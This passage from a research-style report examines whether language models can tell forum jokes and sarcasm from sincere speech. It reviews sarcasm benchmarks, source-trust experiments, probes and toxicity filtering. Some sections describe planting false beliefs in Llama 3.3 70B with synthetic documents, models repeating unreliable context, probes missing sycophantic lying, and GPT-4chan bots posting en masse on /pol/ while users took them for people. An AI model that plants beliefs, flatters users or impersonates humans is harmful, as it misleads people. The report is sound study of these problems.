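|---|---|---|
| Ptáček | Hashtags | 0.874 |
| Riloff | Readers | 0.741 |
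| iSarcasm | Authors | 0.364 |

The last figure is barely better than the F1 of 0.32 that a program would have scored by flagging every tweet, since about 19% of the iSarcasm test tweets were sarcastic. The best program found 79% of the sarcastic tweets, but only 24% of the tweets it flagged were sarcastic. The rarity of sarcasm can't explain the drop from Riloff's collection, where about 20% of the retrieved tweets were sarcastic.

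Outside readers did better than the models, with an F1 of 0.616. They still missed 30% of the tweets that their writers had meant sarcastically, and 45% of the tweets they took as sarcastic were sincere. Oprea and Magdy conclude that the older datasets may have been biased or too easy. A model can do well on tweets labelled by hashtag by learning the style of people who use hashtags.

*SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which 60 teams tried to detect sarcasm in English and Arabic texts labelled by the people who wrote them. The English test had 200 sarcastic texts and 1,200 others. BERT, a standard small language model, scored 0.348 after training on the contest's data. The winning team combined three larger models, added outside sarcasm collections to the training data and scored 0.605. The best Arabic score was 0.563.

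The English score is a little hard to compare with the iSarcasm one because the organisers asked people to write new test texts instead of collecting participants' own tweets, which a crowdsourcing platform had restricted. They had already used this method in Arabic and suspected that it produced clearer signs of sarcasm.

### People against machines

In *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022) gave people the same test, collecting five judgments per text from native speakers. Individual judgments had an F1 of 0.523 in English, below the winning system's 0.605, but a majority vote of the five reached 0.613. The majority vote and the winning system scored almost the same but made different errors.

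| English test | Majority of five readers | Winning system |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic texts recognised (of 200) | 161 | 128 |
| Sincere texts called sarcastic (of 1,200) | 164 | 95 |
| F1 | 0.613 | 0.605 |

The readers caught more sarcasm but also mistook more sincere texts for sarcastic ones. They called 325 texts sarcastic, but the writers had labelled 164 of those sincere, so when most of the five native speakers agreed that a text was sarcastic, they were wrong about half the time. Abu Farha and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using outside readers' labels where the writer's intention matters. Some of the writers' own labels may also be wrong. One tweet labelled sincere reported losing a follower for saying the writer was unwell, and added "Dontcha love Twitter".

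Both readers and the best system did far better when they saw a sarcastic text next to its author's plain rewrite and had to pick the sarcastic one. In English, the readers' majority vote was right 97% of the time and the best system 87%. The high human scores on SARC come from a similar setup, in which Khodak and colleagues showed five people two replies to the same comment, with the thread, and asked which one was sarcastic. The majority was right 92% of the time. People reading a forum don't get pairs of posts in which they know exactly one is sarcastic.

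### What newer models can do

The first systematic comparisons found that large language models fell short at detecting sarcasm. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 roughly matched humans on sentiment, emotional intensity and political stance, but not on sarcasm. SarcasmBench (2024) compared large language models with smaller pretrained ones on yes-or-no sarcasm detection. *Small Wins Big* (Majumder and Sen, 2026) cites it as evidence that even the leading large models were still inadequate.

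More recent results need reading one at a time, because the tasks differ so much.

In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) gave models three Reddit posts with replies, asked whether each reply was sarcastic, and counted an answer as right only if all three judgments were correct. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. GPT-4o got 38.5% right and Gemini 2.0 Flash 37.5%. If the three judgments were independent, GPT-4o would have been right about 73% of the time on each, since 0.73³ ≈ 0.39.

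*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task with 690 lines of television dialogue. Four annotators sorted the lines into seven types of sarcasm (self-deprecating, brooding, deadpan, polite, obnoxious, raging and manic) or marked them as not sarcastic. The researchers scored models by macro-averaged F1, which counts rare types as much as common ones. Gemini 2.5 scored highest, at 0.3664. A fifth trained annotator, working independently, reached 0.6663 on the same lines.

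When unsure, the models tended to answer "not sarcastic" or "deadpan". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning step by step, got 91% of the non-sarcastic lines right but only 33% of the deadpan ones and 6% of the brooding ones. People found these hard too, and the fifth annotator agreed with the others on 55% of the deadpan lines and 39% of the brooding ones. Some of the gap between model and human must come from the unclear boundaries between the categories.

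One error involves a line that resembles in-group joking, where a sitcom character playfully calls a friend a big liar. The annotators marked the line as not sarcastic, but every model labeled it obnoxious sarcasm, apparently because of the rude wording.

Models also lose accuracy when the language is less standard. Majumder and Sen took headlines from the satirical newspaper The Onion and the news site HuffPost and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn some of them into Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They then tested four openly available models without giving them examples, and all four did worse in Hinglish than in English. The best, Phi 4, fell from 69% to 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Giving the models a few examples raised the best Hinglish score only to 62%. There may be similar gaps between varieties of English that a single score would not show, so benchmarks such as BESSTIE separate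 them.

A much smaller model, DistilBERT, reached 84% in Hinglish after training on about 18,800 English headlines and then 2,300 Hinglish ones, which is useful for anyone with a narrow task and little money. But the labels depend only on which outlet published the headline, so DistilBERT could have learned The Onion's style from thousands of examples, and it might do much worse on sarcastic tweets. The researchers also found about 15% of the translations they checked unsatisfactory, and a bad translation can easily lose the joke.

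The newest models in these tests, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, date from the first half of 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

### Does thinking longer help?

Asking a model to reason step by step before answering helps a lot with arithmetic, but the results with sarcasm are mixed and sometimes bad. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RAM-SD*, tested GPT-4o on four sarcasm collections. Its average macro F1 was 67.75 out of 100 without special prompting, 55.67 with step-by-step prompting, and 70.73 with another prompting method, Chain of Contradiction.

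In the Sarc7 test, step-by-step prompts increased accuracy for all five models compared with a plain question, but increased macro F1 for only two, so they seem to have helped mostly with the common labels. Gao and colleagues got better results on the rarer types by having the model name the emotions of the situation and the remark, then look for a mismatch.

Models trained to reason have the same trouble. In the test by Kazemi and colleagues, o3-mini answered 24% of the sarcasm questions correctly and DeepSeek R1 28.5%, both well below GPT-4o. But o3-mini scored 90% on counting objects in long lists, where GPT-4o scored 6.5%. The researchers found that reasoning models gained most on formal problems and least on common sense, humour, sarcasm and causation.

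A plausible explanation is that models often lack the facts they need to detect sarcasm, rather than the reasoning steps. Abu Farha and colleagues sorted the contest's 200 sarcastic English texts by what made the sarcasm recognisable.

| What a reader needs | Texts | Missed by the readers' majority | Missed by the winning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the speaker or the world | 81 | 27 | 44 |
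| A mismatch visible in the text | 87 | 6 | 14 |

The system missed 54% of the texts that depended on outside knowledge but only 16% of those with a visible mismatch. "Really happy that the weather has stayed like this for the whole weekend" is sarcastic if it rained, but the text doesn't show what the weather was. Yet the system got that one right and the readers did not. Abu Farha and colleagues suspect that the system had learned to associate cheerful wording with sarcasm, which is a reasonable guess when nothing else is known.

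Zhou and colleagues get better results by giving the model more material. Their system finds three sarcastic and three non-sarcastic examples similar to the text and has a model explain each one. It also guesses the likely context and picks one of three plans, depending on whether the text seems to break an expectation, rely on outside knowledge, or use simple irony. Several copies of GPT-4o then examine different aspects of the text, such as its literal meaning or exaggeration, and a final copy decides whether it is sarcastic. The system's average macro F1 was 77.74, slightly above the 76.31 of a rival multi-agent method.

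Without the retrieved examples, the system scored 75.05, so most of the improvement over plain GPT-4o came from dividing the work. The examples added about six points on a collection of tweets but nothing on the television dialogue. Some of the gain on the tweets may come from seeing how annotators had used the label "sarcastic", which would help with the test more than with understanding people.

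Seeing the surrounding conversation should in principle help models detect sarcasm, since human annotators often ask for it, but including it does not guarantee an easy test. Of the four collections, only the television dialogue came with context, and Zhou and colleagues' system scored lowest on it, at 69.32. This is probably because many of the jokes depended on the actors' tone of voice, which a transcript loses. Forum posts are written to be read, so their threads might be more useful.

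### Why scores from different tests don't match

The same system scored between 69 and 87 on Zhou and colleagues' four collections, so a model's skill at detecting sarcasm depends on the text it is tested on. Some of the variation comes from style, since tweets rely more on simple irony and political debates more on implied criticism.

It also matters who labelled the data. *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (2018) separates collections labelled by the people who wrote the posts, such as SARC, from the Internet Argument Corpus, which other people annotated. Two of Zhou and colleagues' collections come from that corpus, and annotators also supplied the final labels for the other two. Their 77.74 is therefore a score for detecting perceived sarcasm, and comparing it with the 60.5 from the 2022 contest doesn't show that models have improved by 17 points.

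The share of sarcastic comments in the test data also has a large effect on scores. On comments from Reddit's politics page, a simple word-counting program from Khodak and colleagues picked the sarcastic reply out of a pair 76% of the time. When it had to judge every reply in threads where about 23% of the replies were sarcastic, its F1 was 27 out of 100. Only 0.25% of all comments in SARC carry the sarcasm tag, so scanning a whole forum would be even harder.

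### Readers who hear different things

All of these scores depend on each text having one correct label. Oprea and Magdy had three people label each test tweet, and chose annotators of the same gender and country because earlier research had found that both affect how people define sarcasm. Agreement was still weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.36 to 0.39 between pairs of annotators.

In a 2016 study that Oprea and Magdy describe, trained linguists from India relabelled Riloff's tweets, which Americans had first labelled for sarcasm. Indian and American annotators disagreed with each other more than annotators of the same nationality did. The Indian linguists also disagreed among themselves more than the Americans did, which suggests that, despite their training, they were less sure what they were reading because they knew less about the United States.

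Abu Farha and colleagues summarise a later study by Oprea and Magdy, which found that age, country and being a native speaker of English significantly influenced how well people understood sarcasm. Gender isn't among those factors, but *iSarcasm*, also by Oprea and Magdy, cites evidence that women and men use sarcasm differently, with women tending to be more self-deprecating. In Arabic, familiarity with the writer's dialect matters. The winning Arabic system recognised some sarcasm in local words that the human readers missed, probably because its underlying model had learned from a billion tweets.

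As with reclaimed slurs, a majority vote hides these differences. Corpora such as EPIC and MultiPICo keep each annotator's reading, so researchers can check whose reading a model comes closest to. This is a better way to test detection of perceived sarcasm, but it doesn't help with intended sarcasm.

### Sarcasm tests and forum irony

None of these benchmarks is designed to test taboo-breaking irony from forums. The closest is Metin and Keküllüoğlu's Turkish collection, whose sarcasm concerns refugees, Jews and other targets of hostility. However, it has only 201 sarcastic entries, and its labels are readers' judgments.

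SARC includes comments from all over Reddit, and Khodak and colleagues found more tagged sarcasm on controversial and loosely moderated pages than on strict ones such as r/science. They dropped every reply to a tagged comment, because people answering sarcasm tend to be sarcastic without tagging it. That was a sensible way to get clean labels, but it also removed the threads in which each poster tries to outdo the last, and those contain much of the speech this report is about.

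The usual cues for sarcasm may also mislead a model on forum jokes. Ordinary sarcasm mostly describes a bad situation in cheerful words, as in "I love being ignored", while a post like the one about Millbrook uses hostile words about a situation that hardly bothers anyone. In Khodak and colleagues' word-counting program, "obviously" and "totally" were among the strongest signs of sarcasm, and "lol" and "lmao" were among the strongest signs against it. Such a program might treat the laughter around a mock threat as evidence that the threat is serious.

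A more theoretical approach goes wrong in the other direction. Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, define a text *u* as sarcastic when

sgn(M(u)) ≠ sgn(E(C(u)))

Here M(u) is how positive the literal words are, from −1 to 1. C(u) is the situation in which someone would probably write the text, and E is how positively people would normally judge that situation. sgn gives plus or minus, or neutral for values within 0.05 of zero. With invented numbers, "I love being ignored" might have M = 0.9 and E = −0.7, so the signs differ and the text counts as sarcastic.

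For the Millbrook post, M might be −0.8. Most people have no strong feelings about visitors from the next town, so E might be 0. The signs differ again, and the post counts as sarcastic. But a sincere demand for the ban in the same words would get the same scores and also count as sarcastic, because a taboo statement clashes with social expectations whether or not its author means it.

Inoshita and Mizuno recognize that a mismatch isn't enough to identify sarcasm, so their system also estimates the speaker's intention before a simple statistical model makes the final decision. But a language model estimates that intention from the text and from a situation it has guessed from the same text. This can work well for sarcasm about being ignored, because almost nobody enjoys being ignored, but it is much less reliable when some people who write the sentence really do want the ban.

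A low score on ordinary sarcasm is a reason to doubt that a model can detect forum irony, which usually has fewer cues. A high score is much weaker evidence that it can, because the model may have relied on cues that forum posts lack or reverse. A proper test would need posts with their threads and labels from the people who wrote them. Researchers could ask Reddit users for labels through their accounts, as Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users. They would also need to keep answers that a linguist would throw out, such as "I'm not sure I was joking".

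## What can a model learn about sincerity from text alone?

A language model can learn who tends to joke, and on which boards, to the extent that the text shows it. Sarcasm tests measure only part of this. It involves at least three abilities, and a model trained on the Ashby forum could have any one of them without the others.

- Recognition. Somebody shows the model the Millbrook post and asks whether the author is serious, and the model answers that it is probably a joke.
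- Discounting. Somebody who has never seen the forum asks whether Millbrook people may enter Ashby, and the model answers that of course they may, although its training data contained a demand for a ban.
- Production. Somebody gives the model the thread so far, and it adds a post proposing a moat.

A person who understands the joke doesn't normally come away believing in the ban. In a model, understanding the joke and ignoring its content are much less closely linked, because training rewards these abilities to different degrees.

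### What next-word prediction rewards

In pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a number that is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that came next. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true or whether its author meant it.

Language models easily learn to produce ironic transgressive speech. A thread of mock demands is a training document like any other, and the model lowers its loss by predicting the next mock demand.

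Training rewards recognition only where sincerity changes what follows. Write P(joke) for the model's estimate, from the text so far, that an author is joking, and P(serious) for the chance that the author is not:

P(next) = P(joke) × P(next if joke) + P(serious) × P(next if serious)

If the next words are equally likely whether the post is a joke or serious, the last terms in the two products are equal, P(joke) and P(serious) drop out, and the model can predict those words just as well without distinguishing jokes from serious posts.

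Suppose that 90 of every 100 posts demanding a ban on Millbrook people are jokes, and that the next post is laughter after 60% of the jokes but only 10% of the serious demands (invented figures). A model that ignores sincerity should expect laughter 55% of the time, and its average loss on whether laughter follows is 0.99 bits, compared with one bit for predicting a fair coin toss. A model that could always tell jokes from serious demands would have a loss of 0.92 bits, an improvement of 0.07 bits per post. There would be no improvement if Ashby's regulars laughed at everything, or if the document ended with the post, as Reddit comments do in the Dolma corpus, because there would be no reply to predict.

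Training a model to predict the joke "Everyone from Millbrook should be banned" makes those words more probable but doesn't reward the model for discounting them. Any pressure to keep the ban out of the model's picture of Ashby comes from other documents, such as a bus timetable or a report about Millbrook shoppers at the Ashby market, which the model would predict less well if it treated the ban as real. There might be a few such documents for the Millbrook joke, but there may be none for a joke about something obscure.

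### Working out who is writing

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that predicting the next word can lead a model to infer what the author believes and wants. He illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and a third believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author, whose type isn't stated in the text.

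Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles, each ten statements long. He then used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations, to identify the type of author from the network's state after the fifth statement, with 98% accuracy. When he set the internal state to the average for one type, the network wrote that type's statements 89% of the time. So the network had learned to represent the type of author, and this representation affected what it wrote.

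The method works because the encyclopedia's contributors write different things. Suppose a few pranksters joined who believed none of the first set of statements but copied them out faithfully for fun. Their articles would look exactly like the believers' articles, so the network would gain nothing from distinguishing the two groups. If the pranksters tended to add a statement of their own near the end, recognizing them would help the network predict it. A model can learn about sincerity from text to the extent that jokers write differently from people who mean what they say.

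Attitudes are easier to learn when they show in nearly every sentence. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and setting that unit by hand controlled the sentiment of new reviews. An unhappy customer complains throughout a review, so tracking sentiment helps the network predict much of the text. Deadpan irony is harder to learn this way because the joker tries to hide it.

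Andreas describes the evidence as narrow slices useful for particular tasks, all in English, and doesn't claim that models have a general understanding of authors. He also notes that some training text has no particular communicative intention behind it. That description reasonably fits a post made on a dare.

### Signals of a joke, and how a corpus loses them

On a forum, most of the evidence of whether a post is joking or sincere is outside the post itself. The processing that turns a web page into training text can remove nearly all of that evidence.

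| Signal | Position | How a corpus can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Board or site name | Before the post | Text extraction keeps only the body of the page |
| Author's earlier posts | Before the post | Extraction drops usernames, or the board is anonymous |
| Post being answered | Before the post | The corpus stores each comment separately |
| "/s" tag | End of the post | A filter deletes paragraphs without final punctuation |
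| Replies | After the post | The corpus stores each comment separately, or drops short ones |
| Many copies of the same rant | Other documents | Deduplication keeps one copy |

A clue's position matters because the model predicts text from left to right. A board name at the top of the page helps it predict everything below, so training strongly favors learning what each board is like. A reply such as "he has lived in Millbrook for forty years" comes too late to help predict the post itself, but training on replies rewards the model for picking up earlier clues.

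The "/s" tag is the closest thing in pretraining data to an author's own label for sarcasm. Each time a model predicts whether the tag follows, it gets a little training in recognizing intended sarcasm. Dolma's punctuation rule would delete many of these examples from web pages, so the model would mostly see sarcastic posts without a tag.

This account is inferred from how the steps work, and it doesn't show how much the losses affect a finished model. If the effect is large, a remedy Andreas suggests may help. He notes that even tens of annotated examples dramatically improved results in learning grammar from raw text, and suspects that a small number of documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals, or with more of the social setting, might similarly help language models. For forum text, keeping the thread and the board name would be an easy first step.

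### Truthful voices

Sincerity is different from truth. A sincere flat-earther and someone who imitates one as a joke both make false claims, but only the first believes them. A model that is learning facts should discount what both say, so research on how models separate true text from false is relevant here.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that truthful writers share recognisable features, such as formality, and that a model groups them into a "truthful persona". When a question sounds like one such a writer would answer, the model answers in that voice. The researchers tested this with Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the web is wrong. A probe given only the question could predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, with an F1 of about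 0.65, which suggests that the model had inferred a kind of speaker before it began to answer.

Joshi and colleagues then trained Alpaca further on correct answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. Human judges rated 32% of its answers truthful before this training and 58% after. Training on false answers cut the figure to 7%. Since the facts were unrelated, the model seems to have learned which voice to use. On a separate collection of misconceptions, however, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, a change within the margin of error, while false training lowered it to 31%.

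The structure of the training data determines whether a model can extend an author's reliability to new cases. Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic by invented authors, some of whom consistently misread the symbols. When the reliable authors were right about every symbol, the model attributed correct answers to a reliable author even for a symbol that author had never used. When each author was right about a different set of symbols, the model attributed wrong answers even to the most reliable author, because the most similar author was wrong about the new symbol.

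Forums probably look more like the second case. On 4chan's /b/ board, people asking for intimate advice used the same crude slang as the jokers, so a model would have trouble identifying a distinct sincere style there. The Daily Stormer's articles written in a serious tone would resemble a trustworthy source to a model. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the shared features may be superficial. They also note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, a pattern a model can learn without learning anything about truth.

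### Which sources to believe

A model could discount jokes by learning to distrust their sources. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) give a similar example, in which a Wikipedia article is more useful than a 4chan post for predicting other text.

The researchers trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about famous people whose names they had replaced with random strings. Separate documents explained who each string stood for, and each explanation began with one of two tags, also random strings. Explanations with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the other never did. In a second round, they trained the model on explanations of new strings, with no questions. The explanations under both tags were now correct,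 so any difference between the tags in what the model learned had to come from their past record.

The model learned more from the explanations marked with the tag that had been reliable before. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it also appeared in three other language models, in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image classifier. Among the Pythia models, it became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size.

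Some of the results don't fit a simple explanation based on trust. When asked directly who a string stood for, the model did better on strings introduced by a new tag than on those introduced by the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The effect also appeared only when the person's name came last in the explanation, and it weakened when each training step used more examples.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested whether the model stored which tag had introduced a string. In their standard setup, a probe on the model's activations could not recover the tag, although it could when the string came before the tag. The model therefore probably discounted strings as it learned them, rather than storing them as unreliable and ignoring them later. If pretraining works the same way, the board's name has to be in the document when the model trains on it, because the model may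 not store where the text came from.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, varied how reliable a source was. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot did. For 40 of them, the training data also included unsourced descriptions that matched one outlet or the other, and so showed which was right. The researchers trained the largest GPT-3 model on this data and asked it about the remaining 20.

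| TechNews was right about | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% of chatbots | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right three times out of four, the model chose its version almost every time. That is a sensible policy for choosing between two conflicting reports, but on a forum where three-quarters of the posts are jokes, it would lead the model to treat the sincere quarter as jokes too. The experiment also tested only whether the model could recall a description. Berglund and colleagues tried a version in which the model had to behave in the way the reliable outlet described, but the early results were inconclusive.

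*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as inference from facts seen in training, in which the model treats a source's reliability as a hypothesis that explains the rest of the data. This interpretation suggests that the method should fail when the rest of the data never bears on what the source claimed. Both experiments supplied plenty of outcomes to check claims against, but most posts on /pol/ come with none.

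### A warning label that did little

A later test on a different model is less encouraging. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 40,000 invented documents per fact, such as articles and textbook pages stating that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. The model then used many of these false facts in its work and defended them in arguments.

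Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to make them look more or less credible. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions, to fictional ones or to nobody made no clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat on some tests, though this rewriting changed more than how authoritative the text seemed.

The researchers also put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice reduced belief only in absurd claims, such as a wrong law of gravity. It had little or no effect on more plausible claims, even when a longer version listed what was false. Yet the model easily identified the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy. This is a clear case of a model recognizing that text is false without discounting what it says. By contrast, training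 on chats that told the model to pretend the facts were true blocked learning completely.

Even so, the result is compatible with the tag experiments, because the tags had a track record in the training data, while nothing in Slocum and colleagues' data showed that a warning notice went with wrong answers. Their documents were also all consistent with one another. False facts typically took hold after between roughly 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so one Ashby joke would have almost no effect. A more realistic worry is a running joke that hundreds of people retell in their own words, which deduplication would miss. An absurd joke may be safer than a plausible one, because it conflicts with more of what the model has already learned.

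### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, one of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, suggested mixing non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. Users soon traced the suggestion to a joke posted on Reddit about eleven years earlier.

AI Overviews writes its answers from pages that Google's search engine finds for the question. In this case, search supplied the joke, and the model failed to discount it and repeated it as advice. The failure was in handling the context, meaning the text a model is given when answering. People often cite the case as proof that training on Reddit corrupts a model, but it is weak evidence of what the model had learned in pretraining. Testing that would require asking the same model the same question with search switched off.

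The failure could have happened because the model misjudged the source, or because it judged the source correctly but failed to use that judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits this distinction to a benchmark called Learn2Discern. A model might identify the pizza comment as a joke if asked, and still copy it into a summary because its task is to summarise.

Controlled tests point to the second kind of failure. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models wrote summaries from two sources after being told to ignore the unreliable one, so they did not have to judge reliability entirely on their own. No model managed to keep the unreliable source out. With Reuters as the reliable source, the other source influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 29% of those by GPT-4o and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judged by another language model.

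*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested Gemma and Qwen models on multiple-choice questions, giving them a predictor's choice and stating how often the predictor was right, so the models did not have to judge its reliability themselves. With four options, advice that is right 25% of the time is uninformative, and advice that is right 0% of the time is a reason to pick something else. Both models moved substantially towards the advice in both cases. Having a claim in the context seems to make a model more likely to repeat it, which is a problem for any search tool that retrieves jokes.

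### Looking for sincerity inside the model

If models represent sincerity, probes might find it. *Emo-H2A* (2026), which drives a robot's face from a language model's activations, used sarcastic texts from the 2022 sarcasm contest to build 200 sets of sentences in which the same cheerful quotation followed either a good situation or a bad one. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the reading for how positive the key word was fell by 0.22 on average after the bad situation. The quotation was identical in both cases, so the model's activations reflected the context.

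The readings may not reflect the speaker's attitude, though. A bad situation could lower the reading for any word that follows it, even when the speaker is sincerely making the best of things. The test included no examples of sincere cheerfulness in a bad situation, which would separate the effect of the situation from that of the speaker's attitude.

Other researchers look for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to irony by subtracting the average activation for literal texts from the average for ironic ones. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) does this with up to 500 human-annotated examples per language and category. Its literal texts are image captions, so the direction may partly capture differences between remarks and captions that have nothing to do with irony. Adding such a direction to a model can show that it changes what the model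 writes, but not that the model uses the same direction to decide whether somebody else is joking.

Probes for truth have been tested much more than probes for sincerity, which could have similar problems. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that in a model's early layers, probes trained on plain statements classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. The probes recovered only in the middle layers. Irony often works like an unmarked negation, so a probe trained on plain speech might fail in a similar way. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B carried over between several kinds of truth but missed sycophantic lying, which means telling people what they want to hear. Training on all the kinds together fixed this, so a sincerity probe trained on one narrow collection of jokes would probably work poorly.

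*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about such probes, which may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether it is true. More hopefully, it also reports that the direction separating a past era's beliefs from plain falsehoods is almost unrelated to the direction for truth. A model may therefore represent what a character would endorse separately from what is true, which it would need to do to understand a joker. But a character's endorsement doesn't make the speaker sincere, since the character the Ashby joker plays fully endorses the ban.

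A model's activations depend only on the text it receives. If a sincere resident and a joker post the same two sentences about Millbrook after the same thread, the activations are identical, so no probe can tell the two posts apart. At most, a probe could recover the model's estimate of how often such posts are jokes, for example nine times in ten.

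## Does training on forum text make a model worse, or easier to correct?

Training on forum text seems to do both in small models. Models trained on 4chan posts write more abusive text when nobody intervenes, but in a 2025 experiment they also became easier to steer away from abuse. That experiment used models far weaker than today's and counted every 4chan post as toxic, so it can't show whether the models learned to tell jokes from hostility.

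### GPT-4chan

The best-known model trained on forum text is GPT-4chan, made in 2022 by Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who makes YouTube videos. He took GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and trained it further on the /pol/ posts that Papasavva and colleagues had collected. The Next Web reported that he also built in the board's thread structure so that the model could post like a real user.

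Kilcher then let bots running the model post on /pol/. According to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. /pol/ gets around 150,000 posts a day, so at their peak the bots were writing about one post in ten. Users were confused at first, then concluded from the volume that a bot was posting. Kilcher said users had mostly wondered why somebody from the Seychelles was posting in every thread and talking slightly incoherently about themselves. GPT-4chan could clearly produce the board's jokes, whether or not it could recognise or discount them.

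Kilcher also claimed that training on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model" (Fortune, 2022). His evidence was that GPT-4chan slightly outscored both GPT-J and the much larger GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions.

The scores don't support the claim. GPT-4chan picked the true answer to 22.5% of the multiple-choice questions, and random guessing would have scored 22.6%. GPT-J and GPT-3 did worse than guessing because they had learned the misconceptions the questions target. The Gradient argues that the extra training made GPT-J forget some of these misconceptions and answer more randomly. By that reasoning, training GPT-J on random strings would have raised its score even more.

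GPT-4chan also did better on TruthfulQA when it had to write its own answers. But the benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it avoids stating anything false, so an irrelevant reply passes. The Gradient adds that the program grading the answers had probably not been trained on text like GPT-4chan's. Kilcher himself admitted that the benchmark might be at fault.

A less famous idea of his is more relevant to filters. In the model's documentation, which he posted as ykilcher under the title *GPT-4chan*, he suggests detecting toxic text by comparing two probabilities:

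score = log P(text under GPT-4chan) − log P(text under GPT-J)

A high score means that a text is much more likely on /pol/ than elsewhere. He reports promising first results but gives no figures. The score would also reflect the board's style, though, so a harmless in-joke in /pol/ slang could score as high as a sincere insult.

GPT-4chan showed that a model can reproduce a forum's style convincingly when the last stage of its training uses little except that forum's text. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, disabled access to it after more than 1,400 downloads. Developers of general models face a different choice, because forum text is a small part of their pretraining data and is followed by post-training.

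### What filtering cost earlier models

Two earlier studies instead removed toxic text and measured what the model lost. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the C4 web corpus after removing every document that Perspective scored above a cutoff of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. They then gave each model the openings of texts, generated 25 continuations of each opening, and counted how often at least one scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

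| Training text | Documents kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered C4 | 100% | 87% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Filtering clearly reduced toxic output. It also raised the loss, meaning the models predicted text less well. Most of the rise was on toxic text, as expected, since the models had seen so little of it. Overall, the most heavily filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

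Filtering made the model worse at predicting some harmless text. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well, but after filtering it did worse on the sentences about women. Its predictions also worsened more than average on text about Hispanic Americans and tweets in African American English, probably because Perspective tends to overestimate the toxicity of such text. Training on the strictest corpus also made toxicity harder to detect from the model's internal activations. The F1 of a small classifier fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

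When Perspective scored continuations above 0.75, human raters judged far fewer of them to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew with stronger filtering. After the strongest measures, most of the high scores were false alarms. Of the outputs from the most filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Automatic scores therefore become less reliable as a model becomes less toxic, which matters for every later experiment that uses them.

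Welbl and colleagues also trained a model on the unfiltered corpus and filtered its output instead. For each prompt the model wrote up to four continuations, and a separate classifier chose one. Toxic output fell to 31% on toxic prompts and 5% on harmless ones, lower than with any data filter. Adding the strictest data filter lowered these rates further, to 8% and 1%. Toxic training data therefore gave no advantage in this experiment, though the correction came from an outside classifier and did not depend on what the model had learned about toxicity.

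In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. For one series, they removed documents that scored above various toxicity thresholds on Perspective. For a contrasting model, they used an inverse filter to remove the least toxic documents. They then trained each model further on question answering and compared it with a model pretrained on the unfiltered text.

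| Filter | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Removes scores above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
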